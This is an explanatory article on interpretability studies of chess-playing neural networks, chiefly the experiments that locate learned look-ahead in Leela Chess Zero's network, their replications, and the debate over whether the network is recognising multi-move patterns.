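# Tests of look-ahead and learned concepts in chess-playing neural networks

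## What are these networks, and how can an interpretation of one be tested?

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are computer programs that play board games better than any human. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, a game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2018, based on AlphaZero's design. KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu. Each program uses a neural network, a very large formula whose internal settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than taken from a programmer's knowledge of the game. Anyone can download the weights of Leela or KataGo, but they are millions of numbers, and a chess player can't tell from reading them why the program chose a particular move.

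Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes to reach its answer. Chess suits this research because other programs can check which move was right and players already have words for most of what happens on the board. Researchers have claimed that Leela represents its own future moves and uses them to choose the present one, and that AlphaZero holds chess concepts that humans lack but can learn. The Go program KataGo is a useful comparison because researchers found a way to beat it by training an opponent, without any account of its internals. How much an interpretation adds to existing knowledge depends on what people can check, and checking requires some knowledge of how the network works.

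### What goes in and what comes out

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the input to AlphaZero's chess network as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Twelve grids show where each kind of piece stands, six for the player to move and six for the opponent, and two more record repetitions. The stack includes a set of these fourteen grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it. The remaining seven grids hold castling rights, the move count and similar facts.

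The network computes two outputs from a position in a single pass. The policy output gives every legal move a probability. The value output estimates how the game will end. AlphaZero's value output is one number between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, while Leela's has separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In symbols, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, p the list of move probabilities and v the value.

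KataGo's network takes a Go board and produces the same pair of outputs as Leela's. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added other outputs, including the final score, the final owner of each point on the board and the opponent's next move. These make training more efficient, and KataGo doesn't use its prediction of the opponent's move when it plays. Unlike Leela's policy output, KataGo's network is explicitly trained to predict a future move.

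### Tree search and self-play

A program can simply play the move with the highest probability. The full engines add Monte Carlo tree search, a program outside the network that explores lines of play. The search starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the value to the running average of every move along the line, then starts again from the current position. Each position examined counts as one visit.

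Wu gives the rule by which KataGo's search decides where to go next. At every step it picks the move c with the largest total of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)),

where V(c) is the average value found so far beneath the move, P(c) its probability from the policy output, N(c) the visits already spent on it, and N the visits spent on all the alternatives together. Suppose 100 visits have gone out from a position. Move A has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, which makes 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. Move B has an average value of 0.05, a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits, which makes 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27. Of the two, the search tries B next, although A looks better so far, because it has hardly examined B. When time is up, the engine plays the move with the most visits. A move whose probability is close to zero gets very few, so a bad first impression from the network can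 take a lot of searching to correct.

The network's guidance lets the search be highly selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the engine it played against.

Training starts from random weights. The program plays against itself, with tree search choosing the moves for both sides (800 simulations a move in AlphaZero's case). Each finished game then supplies a target for each output. The value output should have predicted the result z, and the policy output should have matched π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make

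(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

as small as possible. The first term grows with the error in the value, the second with the mismatch between policy and search, and the third keeps the weights θ from growing large. A better network makes for a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round. AlphaZero went through 44 million games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and then lost none of 100 games to the version of Stockfish it faced. Wu trained KataGo on 4.2 million games in 19 days, using fewer than 30 graphics processors.

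Tree search looks ahead by design, but the dispute about Leela concerns a narrower kind of look-ahead, in which the network uses information about future moves within one pass, with the search switched off. The policy output is trained to match the conclusions of a search of hundreds of positions. This puts some pressure on the network both to work out later moves internally and to store which arrangements of pieces tend to go with which moves. Training rewards the right probabilities however the network arrives at them, so the training method cannot show whether the network looks ahead.

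### Where Leela stands in 2026

Leela is one of the strongest chess engines, but not the strongest. In the season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest, that ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 points to 41 in the final (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela, the runner-up in each of the six previous seasons, did not reach the final. In November 2026 it reached the final of the championship's cup and lost narrowly to Stockfish, with four wins, five losses and fifteen draws. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes Leela's current architecture, lists one cup and two other events of the same championship that Leela won ahead of Stockfish.

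*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) calls Leela the strongest neural chess engine. This description excludes Stockfish, which *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) classes as a classical engine that makes heavier use of search. Reckless would now also have to be excluded for the description to hold.

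These rankings are for the engine with search. The look-ahead studies examine the network alone, which is weaker. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot that plays from Leela's policy output without search and has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess site Lichess. That is below the best humans and far above most amateurs. The network they studied is also older, with 109 million weights. Its successor, BT4, has 191 million. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes BT4 as having the same basic form, with 15 layers and one set of activations per square, but with 32 attention heads per layer instead of 24. A finding about the older network is a reason to look for the same thing in BT4, but it doesn't show that BT4 has it.

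### Why Leela's network is convenient to study

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A language model splits text into word fragments, called tokens, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers after every layer, so a researcher can examine or overwrite the list for h4 without changing the other 63. Monroe and colleagues contrast this with earlier chess transformers whose tokens were the successive moves of a game or the internal channels of another network. In those designs, the lists do not correspond to individual squares.

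The last step of the computation helps as well. Leela scores a move from the final numbers on just two squares: the source square, where the piece starts, and the target square, where it lands. One small network turns the source square's list into a vector a, another turns the target square's list into a vector b, and the score is their dot product:

score(source → target) = a · b.

Leela then discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Information from elsewhere on the board can therefore affect the score of a knight move to g6 only if it reaches the knight's square or g6 before this final step. A researcher who suspects that a distant square matters can look for the route that information takes from that square.

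The list for h4 need not be about h4, since the network can bring in information from anywhere on the board, so researchers have to show what the list contains. Leela's attention also includes a component, which Monroe and colleagues call Geometric Attention Bias, that uses a compressed summary of the whole board to adjust how much information moves between squares. Jenner and colleagues expect this to make it much harder to explain why information moves where it does, although researchers can still see where it moved.

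### The tools

A puzzle from Jenner and colleagues illustrates all the definitions. White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. "Move" here means one action by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply, so the puzzle has three moves. White makes the 1st and 3rd, and Black makes the 2nd. A sequence like this, in which both sides play their best moves, is called a principal variation. The target square of the 1st move is g6, and the target square of the 3rd is h4.

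Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output, such as the 768 numbers on h4 halfway through the network. A layer is one round of computation. In each layer, squares exchange information and then each updates its own numbers, so after one layer the activations on g6 might already reflect the black pawn that attacks it. An attention head is a component of a layer that moves information from one square's activations to another's. In the puzzle, a head might carry information from h4, where the mate will happen, to g6, where the knight has to go first. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 360 heads, and each head has 4,096 strengths, one for each ordered pair of squares.

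A probe is a small model that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. For instance, it might predict that White's second move from now will be to h4, before the knight has moved. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. A flexible probe might even have computed the answer itself, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

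The remaining tools interfere with the network. Ablation removes a component or connection by setting it to zero. For example, a researcher might cut the link from h4 to g6 in a single head and check whether the network still prefers the knight move. Activation patching replaces activations with those from an altered position. A researcher might add a pawn on the h-file that would block the rook's check, run the network on that board, and copy the resulting activations on h4 into a run on the original board. If the knight move then loses much of its probability, the choice depended on something in the original h4 activations. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. For example, a researcher might push the activations away from a direction that represents king safety and check whether a sacrifice like the knight's becomes more likely.

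Researchers usually measure such effects in log odds. If the correct move has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Lowering its log odds by 1.88 reduces its odds to e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, which is a probability of 0.153/1.153, about 13%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to 58%, but from 99% only to 94%. Log odds suit these networks because an intervention that lowers one move's score by 1.88, and leaves the other scores unchanged, lowers that move's log odds by exactly 1.88.

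### What an interpretation can be asked to do

One possible interpretation is that a certain attention head carries information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st. Researchers could test this claim in five ways, from weakest to strongest.

1. It can fit positions that its author has already looked at. Someone goes through twenty puzzles, sees the head link the two squares in most of them, and describes what the head does.

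2. It can hold on unseen positions. Researchers check probes in this way, by training them on some puzzles and scoring them on the rest.

3. It can name an intervention whose effect researchers then measure against a control. If the claim is right, cutting the one link should hurt the correct move more than cutting the head's 4,095 other links. Without the comparison a drop means little, because damage to many parts of a network will make it play worse.

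4. It can forecast behaviour that nobody has observed, such as a class of positions the network will misplay, written down before anyone runs the network on them.

5. It can yield a way to beat the system, so that an opponent armed with the interpretation wins games it would otherwise have lost.

The last test supports an interpretation only if the win depended on that interpretation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), the attacking program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its weights, so beating KataGo did not by itself show that anyone understood the network. An interpretation can also fail this test and still be correct, because an accurate account of something the network does well may give an opponent nothing to exploit. Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters does not quite fit on this scale,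 since it measures whether people can use an interpretation on positions they have not seen before.

A prediction made before the test deserves more credit than an explanation made after it, because it is less likely to fit the results by luck. Suppose each head has a 1 in 100 chance of showing some striking pattern by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 360 heads shows the pattern is then 1 − 0.99^360, or about 97%. Someone who searches all the heads would therefore nearly always find one to explain, while someone who named a head in advance would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being right by luck. Researchers also choose the layer, the squares, the kind of puzzle and the measure of effect, and each choice made after seeing the results makes a good fit easier to find.

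An idea suggested by a pattern in old data can become as credible as one proposed in advance if it leads to a successful new prediction, on fresh positions, that would probably have failed if the idea were wrong. The work of Jenner and colleagues includes both kinds of idea. One of them, Vasil Georgiev, noticed a particular attention head during exploratory runs and conjectured what it was for, and that conjecture then needed its own test. Their main hypothesis came from the network's design. Leela scores the present move from its source and target squares, so they guessed that information about a future move would be stored on that move's source or target square. They used this guess to choose which of the 64 squares to interfere with.

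## Does Leela's choice of move depend on information about its future moves?

On hard tactical puzzles, Leela's choice of move often depends on information about its future moves. Jenner and colleagues ran four experiments on Leela with its tree search switched off. In three, they disrupted a part of the computation connected with a later move and measured how much the probability of the correct current move fell. In the fourth, they trained a probe to read the later move from the activations. Each experiment found an effect much larger than its control. But the puzzles are few and unusual, and most begin with a sacrifice, which affects the results considerably.

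### Choosing the puzzles

The researchers began with about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from games between people. In each puzzle, one player has an advantage that only one move preserves, and Lichess supplies the principal variation. In the knight puzzle from the previous section, that variation is knight to g6, pawn takes knight, and rook from d4 to h4, checkmate.

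Plenty of Lichess puzzles need no look-ahead. A knight that attacks king and queen at once makes a recognisable shape, and a network could learn to play such moves from the shape alone. To remove puzzles of this kind, the researchers used a second network as a filter. Little Demon 2 is a small relative of Leela, with 390,000 weights to Leela's 109 million. According to the paper, a puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

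- Little Demon 2 gives none of the player's own moves in the principal variation more than 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The second condition limits the set to puzzles that Leela solves, because when Leela fails, it may have followed any of many wrong lines, and a researcher would not know which to look for. The third condition makes the reply predictable. Otherwise, there would be no single 3rd move to find. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original collection.

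Two later studies that reused the researchers' code describe the conditions differently. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and Sandmann and colleagues say that Little Demon 2 had to give the first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%, and neither mentions a condition on how it rates the player's later moves. This version is more plausible because, under the paper's wording, the knight puzzle would qualify only if Little Demon 2 also overlooked a checkmate in one move. Sandmann and colleagues got 23,601 puzzles with the stricter numbers, close to the original count, so Jenner and colleagues probably used them too.

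The paper states that the researchers set the filter's thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on any interpretability result. However, they had seen results before they decided to filter at all. In a post about the work, Erik Jenner, who led the project, says that the team first ran experiments on ordinary tactics puzzles and got promising but noisy results, often with small effects. Discarding the puzzles that a weak network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner", he writes. The effect sizes therefore describe positions in which the team already had reason to expect large effects.

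### Altering the position

Activation patching copies activations from a second position, and what the experiment can detect depends on which position is used. If the two boards differ a lot, activations will differ everywhere, and overwriting almost any of them could change Leela's move. So the researchers wanted boards that differ in one detail whose importance becomes clear only some moves later.

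For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, each of which added a pawn, removed a pawn, or moved some other piece to an empty square. It kept a change if Leela's probability for the original correct move dropped below 10% while the move's log odds in Little Demon 2's output fell by no more than 0.2. A drop of 0.2 would take a move from 5% to about 4.1%. The program also discarded changes that clearly improved the position for the player to move, because these tend to lower the original move's probability by offering something better, such as a queen to capture. Of the remaining changes, it chose the one that altered Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

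In the knight puzzle, the changed square is h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king on the h-file. A piece on h6 blocks the rook's check from h4, so White has given up a knight for nothing. Little Demon 2 never rated the knight move highly, so its output hardly changes.

The thresholds also provide a reference point for the effects measured in the experiments. Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% on the original board and less than 10% on the altered one, so swapping the whole board lowers the move's log odds by more than 2.2 in every puzzle.

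Leela normally receives the seven previous positions along with the current one, but an altered position has no real history. The researchers found that changing the history usually made little difference to Leela's output but occasionally made a large one, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without a history, and used this version throughout. It solved the puzzles as well as the original network and was competitive in games against it.

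### Overwriting one square at a time

In the first experiment, the researchers patched each of the 64 squares after each of the 15 layers, making 960 separate interventions for each puzzle.

In the early layers of the knight puzzle, overwriting h6 necessarily does the most damage, because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the late layers, overwriting g6 does the most damage, which also follows from the design, since Leela scores the knight move partly from the final numbers on g6. The informative result comes from the middle layers, where overwriting h4 does the most damage. That square is still empty, and the rook will land on it two moves later.

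The same pattern holds on average over the puzzles. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), overwriting the target square of the 3rd move lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, with a margin of error of 0.04. For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. These maxima averaged 0.55.

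This control is demanding because it compares the 3rd move's target square with whichever of 61 other squares has the largest effect, and the target square's effect is still more than three times as large. The effect of 1.88 is also large compared with the 2.2 or more from swapping the entire board. By layer 10, then, much of Leela's preference for the correct knight move depends on the numbers stored for the target square of a future move.

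The selection of altered boards favours a result of this kind, because the program looked for changes that a weak network overlooks, and many of these will spoil a later move instead of the present one. But the selection does not determine where Leela stores the relevant information, which could have stayed on h6, gone straight to g6, or been spread thinly over the board. The average also hides variation, since Jenner says that the effect appears in a "striking fraction" of the puzzles, but not in all of them.

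### One link in one attention head

If h4 holds information that the knight move depends on, some part of the network must move that information to the knight's squares before Leela scores the move. To find that part, the researchers applied the same patching method to attention heads, replacing one head's output at a time with its output on the altered board. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359 heads.

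The head L12H12 has 4,096 entries, one for the strength of the link from each square to each square. In the knight puzzle, the link from h4 to g6 runs from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st. The researchers noticed that the entry for the link between these two moves' target squares was often large, and in 29.8% of the puzzles it was the largest of all 4,096. If every entry were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen in about one in 4,096 puzzles.

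They then set this one entry to zero and changed nothing else. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. As a control, they zeroed the head's other 4,095 entries all at once. When they sorted the puzzles by size of effect, zeroing the single entry lowered the log odds much more than zeroing all the others.

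The researchers changed only one of the roughly 1.5 million attention strengths that Leela computes for each position. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain the result, because the control does far more general damage and has less effect. The head's place in the network also fits the first experiment, in which the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target square matters most from layer 12 onwards.

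But in most of the puzzles, cutting the link caused a drop of less than 1.5. So L12H12 is one route among several, or is necessary only in some positions. Jenner and colleagues call it one mechanism behind the shift from one square to the other, and say that other heads may play a similar role.

The researchers describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of moves on the board. The head copies information from one square to another within a single pass through the network.

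### Heads that follow a piece's moves

An account of look-ahead must also explain how the network could work out what a future move would achieve. For example, sacrificing a knight to get a rook to h4 is worthwhile only because of what the rook attacks from there.

Leela has many attention heads whose strong links connect squares that one type of piece could move between. In a knight head, for instance, each square draws mainly on the squares a knight's move away. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention tables for random positions, and found them spread fairly evenly through the layers. They left out kings, because few puzzles involve king moves, and pawns, because a pawn captures differently from how it advances and separate heads seem to handle the two. They found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that Leela combines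 rook and bishop heads for queens.

The researchers conjectured that Leela uses these heads partly to assess the consequences of later moves. If so, blocking information from leaving the 3rd move's target square should hurt Leela's choice of move, provided the block is in the heads for the piece making that 3rd move. For a rook move to h4, they cut every link out of h4 in all 29 rook heads, except the link back to d4, where the rook starts. Keeping that link let the network still represent that the rook can reach h4, but not what the rook would do there.

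The test covered only puzzles whose principal variation continues past the 3rd move, so that there were consequences left to assess. The knight puzzle illustrates the method but is not in this group, because it ends in mate on the 3rd move. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5.

Two controls had little effect. One made the same cut in heads belonging to other types of piece, and the other cut the links out of a random square. The damage therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece, as the conjecture predicts.

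This result covers many more puzzles than the one for L12H12, but the intervention is much less targeted. For a rook, it removes 63 links in each of 29 heads, about 1,800 in total. Jenner and colleagues point out that these heads probably also do many simpler jobs. Even a network that did no look-ahead would need information about which squares lie on the same line as h4, and the experiment cannot fully separate that use from assessing what the rook would do next.

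### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

The interventions show that the 3rd move's target square holds important information, but not that this information identifies the 3rd move. To test whether it does, the researchers trained a probe with the same form as L12H12.

An attention head sets the strength of a link by comparing the numbers on two squares. The probe does the same. Write h(y) for the list of 768 numbers on square y after some layer, t₁ for the target square of the 1st move, and t₃ for the target square of the 3rd. The probe is given t₁, which anyone can read from Leela's policy output, and assigns a probability to every square y:

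Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ].

U and V are learned 32 by 768 matrices, and c is a learned constant. V reduces the numbers on t₁ to 32, U does the same for the candidate square y, and the dot product of the two lists is the score for y. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe compares g6 with each square and succeeds if h4 scores highest.

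A second probe of the same form, with its own tables U′ and V′, then looks for the source square s₃ of the 3rd move:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h(t₃) + c′ ].

For the knight puzzle, the second probe should start from h4 and pick d4. It receives the true target square in training, but the first probe's prediction of that square in testing.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% (±1 point) after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The abstract describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but the results describe it as accuracy in predicting the target square, which is the safer reading.

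The probe is too simple to solve chess puzzles itself. It compares two squares at a time, using about 49,000 learned numbers, and its poor score on the random network confirms that Leela's trained layers do most of the computation. The high accuracy is also partly due to the filter, which kept only puzzles with a predictable reply and a 3rd move that Leela would find. A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, so this experiment is convincing mainly because the patching experiment had already found that Leela's output depends on the numbers stored for the same square.

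### What the researchers predicted and what they found by looking

The guess that Leela stores future moves on their source or target squares came from the network's design, not from the data. In the knight puzzle, the candidate squares are h7 and g6 for Black's capture, and d4 and h4 for the rook move. Of these, h4 and g6 matter, but g6 would matter anyway as the target of the knight move, so only h4 supports the guess.

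So the guess was partly right. Source squares had little effect for the 3rd move or even the 1st, and the researchers say they don't know why. The opponent's move also had little effect, and they suggest that the reply in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much attention, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the player's own move look any worse. They don't test either explanation in the paper.

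The team was also not confident in the part of the guess that proved correct. Jenner writes that the importance of the 3rd move's target square surprised them, though before the project he had felt fairly sure that a network this strong must do something like search. The experiments confirmed his belief about what Leela does and showed him where in the network it happens. A reader who doubted that a single pass could involve future moves would learn more from them.

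The researchers found L12H12 by ranking 360 heads by their effect on the puzzles. They then inferred its function from its attention in those puzzles, and cut the link in the same puzzles. With thousands of positions and an effect this large, the result is unlikely to be due to sampling luck. But the paper reports no test of the head on puzzles set aside in advance, so it is unclear how much the finding depends on this particular collection.

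The test of the piece heads can more reasonably be called a prediction, because the researchers chose the heads for their attention patterns in random positions, and a fixed rule then determined which heads and which square to cut in each puzzle. The probe was tested on new puzzles, but they had been selected with the same filter as its training set.

### How much depends on sacrifices

In the knight puzzle, the first two moves have the same target square because Black captures the knight where it lands. The first two moves share a target square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. The filter caused this increase because a weak network tends to miss moves that give up a piece, so puzzles that start with a sacrifice pass the filter more often.

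The researchers analyzed the remaining 17% of puzzles, roughly 3,800, separately and found weaker effects in nearly every experiment. Most of the patterns kept their general form, but the main result for L12H12 was reversed. In these puzzles, cutting the link from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's does less damage than cutting the other 4,095 links. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different and less important function in such positions, since replacing its whole output also has much less effect there.

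Cruz divided the puzzles further by which moves share a target square. In puzzles exactly three moves long whose first two moves land on the same square, replacing the output of L12H12 causes an average drop of 0.73, the largest for any head in any group. When all three moves land on different squares, no head stands out. Within the first group, the link from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's matters most when the 3rd move gives checkmate. The knight puzzle has both features, a sacrifice followed by mate, so the paper's main example is the type of position where this head has its strongest effect.

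Because the first two moves both end on g6, that square might matter as the place where the pawn captures rather than where the knight lands. Jenner and colleagues checked this on puzzles in which the two moves have different target squares. The 2nd move's target square didn't stand out there, as it should have if that move were the important one. They also cut the link in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 2nd's, which had an even smaller effect than cutting the link to the 1st's. Cruz likewise found no group of puzzles in which a separate target square for the 2nd move had a significant direct effect. A probe could still predict the opponent's reply from the activations with high accuracy, so Leela represents the reply even though patching its target square changes little.

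The evidence for L12H12 therefore applies only to sacrifices. The broader finding, that the 3rd move's target square is unusually important, also holds in positions without sacrifices, but the effect is weaker.

### What the experiments leave open

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they acknowledge that they cannot describe the procedure it follows. They examined a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several, so they use the term "look-ahead" rather than "search". They also note that the positions they tested are unusually complex and that chess may reward look-ahead more than most tasks do.

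Jenner says the look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions, though he describes this as an informal impression. He adds that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. The experiments don't measure how much of Leela's playing strength comes from look-ahead.

He found evidence of search fairly easy to get, though he had assumed that this would require a good understanding of the network. In his view, the team made little progress on understanding how Leela works. The experiments locate information and show that the output depends on it, but they don't provide a way to calculate Leela's move without running Leela. As a commenter on his post objected, they are also compatible with a network that has memorised a great many multi-move patterns.

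### The published version and the repeats

The paper first appeared in June 2024, and a revised version followed later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The main numbers are the same in both. Jenner and colleagues first called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead but changed this in the revision to "clear evidence", which is milder and better suited to experiments of this kind.

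The revision also extends the claim from the policy output to the value output. The researchers repeated the interventions but measured the log odds Leela gives to winning instead of the log odds of the correct move. The results were similar. Disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.49, about as much as before, though another head in the last layer, L14H3, was important only for the value output. This adds less than a new experiment would, because the two outputs share all 15 layers and separate only at the end. Damage to the shared layers should therefore affect both, as the researchers expected.

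Other researchers have repeated the main tests twice. Cruz used the same adapted network and puzzles, with a modified version of the original code, and reproduced the patching results for puzzles with and without a shared target square. He also grouped the puzzles by where the moving pieces start and found no significant role for source squares in any group. This supports the original finding on a point the first paper left unexplained. Most of his study concerns longer lines and alternative moves.

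Sandmann and colleagues made more changes, using the original network without the extra training and giving it the full history of each game. They paired each altered position with the history of the unaltered one, so the last step in that history was no longer a legal move. To check whether this mismatch affected the results, they tried two other setups, one of which used the adapted network, and got qualitatively the same results. Finding the effects in the original network removes one possible doubt about the first study, that the extra training had created them.

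Of their 23,601 solved puzzles, 20,670 yielded a usable altered position. They dropped puzzles in which the squares they wanted to compare coincided, which left 12,080 for patching. They found the same pattern as Jenner and colleagues, and their probe reached 90%. Their measure for the 3rd move is slightly more generous than the original paper's, because it takes the largest effect among the target squares of the 3rd move and all later moves in the principal variation. Their main purpose was to run the same tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

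These repeats make a simple error or a lucky run very unlikely, but they are not fully independent. Both built on the code that Jenner and colleagues released, drew their solved puzzles from the same Lichess collection using the same kind of filter, and studied the same network, apart from the small amount of extra training.

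## Is this look-ahead, or recognition of familiar multi-move patterns?

Leela's choice of move could depend on what it stores for a future square even if it never works out what would happen there. A commenter on Jenner's post about the experiments explained how, using the knight puzzle. In training, a network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. That rule would sometimes fail, and the network would learn exceptions. For example, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, and a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough games, the network would have learned a detailed pattern that spans three moves and includes whether Black guards h4.

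A network that recognizes familiar multi-move patterns would respond to the experiments much as one that looks ahead would. Overwriting h4 would remove one of the pattern's conditions and make the knight move less likely. A probe could pick out h4 because the pattern involves that square. The critic therefore argued that these methods can't separate the two accounts even in principle. Any network that reliably solves the puzzles must process this information, and the dispute is about how the network arrives at it.

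### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different predictions for positions unlike those in training. The critic uses "look-ahead" to mean a general procedure in which the network predicts a move, works out the resulting position, predicts the next move from there, and assesses the position at the end of the line. Suppose no training game had included a bishop blocking this mate on h6. A network with the general procedure could still reject the knight move by combining two ordinary facts, that the bishop can reach h6 and that a piece there blocks the rook. A network that relies on patterns would play the knight move, because it had not learned this exception to the pattern in training.

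Jenner doubted that networks divide so neatly. A network that had seen a bishop block a rook's mate on h4 might apply what it learned only to h4, or to the whole h-file, to rook mates anywhere on the board, or even to a rook that traps a queen. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle of this range, citing its attention heads that follow a piece's moves, which seem to be useful in a wide variety of positions. The critic accepted that Leela has general parts of this kind but thought them insufficient, because detecting that the bishop can reach h6 doesn't help if the network has never learned that this prevents the mate.

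The critic also proposed training a network both to choose moves and to report whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical motif removed from the mate examples only. The network would still learn to play every move of that combination. If it looks ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and report the mate, but if it depends on patterns it could not, since no example had linked that motif with mate. The critic expected a success rate at or near zero. Jenner expected success with a narrow motif and was less sure about a broad one, such as every mate on the back rank. He added that the outcome would depend on how much computation the two outputs share. Neither ran the experiment.

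### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, the critic published a test that requires no new training and uses Leela's value output, which estimates its chance of winning. If Leela chooses the right move because it has found a mate, the estimate should be close to 100%. If it chooses the move because similar moves have often worked in similar positions, the estimate could be moderate or low.

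The test used chess problems, which people compose for solvers and which seldom resemble positions from games. The critic collected 193,704 from the website of the German association for chess composition. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, he had 54,424, all with White to move and win. In many of these, White is winning whatever happens and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training doesn't reward. He therefore kept only the 1,895 with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten. (Chess players count only the winner's own moves here, so a mate in three takes five moves in all.)

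Leela's preferred first move was correct in slightly more than half of the problems. Accuracy generally rose with the length of the mate, whereas longer mates are harder for people and for engines that calculate. Leela's average estimate of the winning chances was about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it missed. Even for solved problems, the estimate dropped towards zero when White was far behind in material, although a player who had found the mate would disregard the missing pieces.

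These estimates make it unlikely that Leela usually finds the mate when it picks the right move, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does. If Leela's estimate were 100% whenever it found a mate and 30% otherwise, an average of 40% would mean that it had found the mate in about one in seven of the problems it solved. Nothing in the data confirms that split, and the critic noted that the estimates for solved and unsolved problems were distributed similarly. But he acknowledged that the results also fit a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps.

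The result about length is much weaker evidence. The critic himself suggested that shorter problems have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to fit something elegant. If so, the shorter problems in this collection tend to be harder, and a network that did look ahead might also do worse on them.

Puzzles from real games show the opposite trend. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests BT4, the newer Leela network, on Lichess mate puzzles of different lengths, without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports a similar test of the same network, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move preserves the mate.

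| Accuracy of BT4 without search | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |
| *Beyond Search-Imitation* | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Part of the fall in the second row comes from the scoring, because a longer mate offers more chances to go wrong. After the right first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If that is as hard as an average mate in four, Leela finds the first move in 58.0/77.2, or about 75%, of the mates in five. The same rough correction gives 83% for mates in four and 94% for mates in three, so the first move itself probably gets harder to find as the mate gets longer.

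The critic said look-ahead would produce this result. But the pattern account can explain it too, since a longer combination has more conditions and any particular version of it will be rarer in training. So we can't use accuracy by length to decide between the two accounts in either collection.

### Jenner's reply and what remains in dispute

Jenner thought the composed problems were too hard to be informative. He guessed that Leela often doesn't find the point of the problem and gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural for other reasons. In that case, a low estimate of its winning chances would be unsurprising. His team had used the weak-network filter to exclude such cases, so that a correct answer would be better evidence that Leela had detected the tactic.

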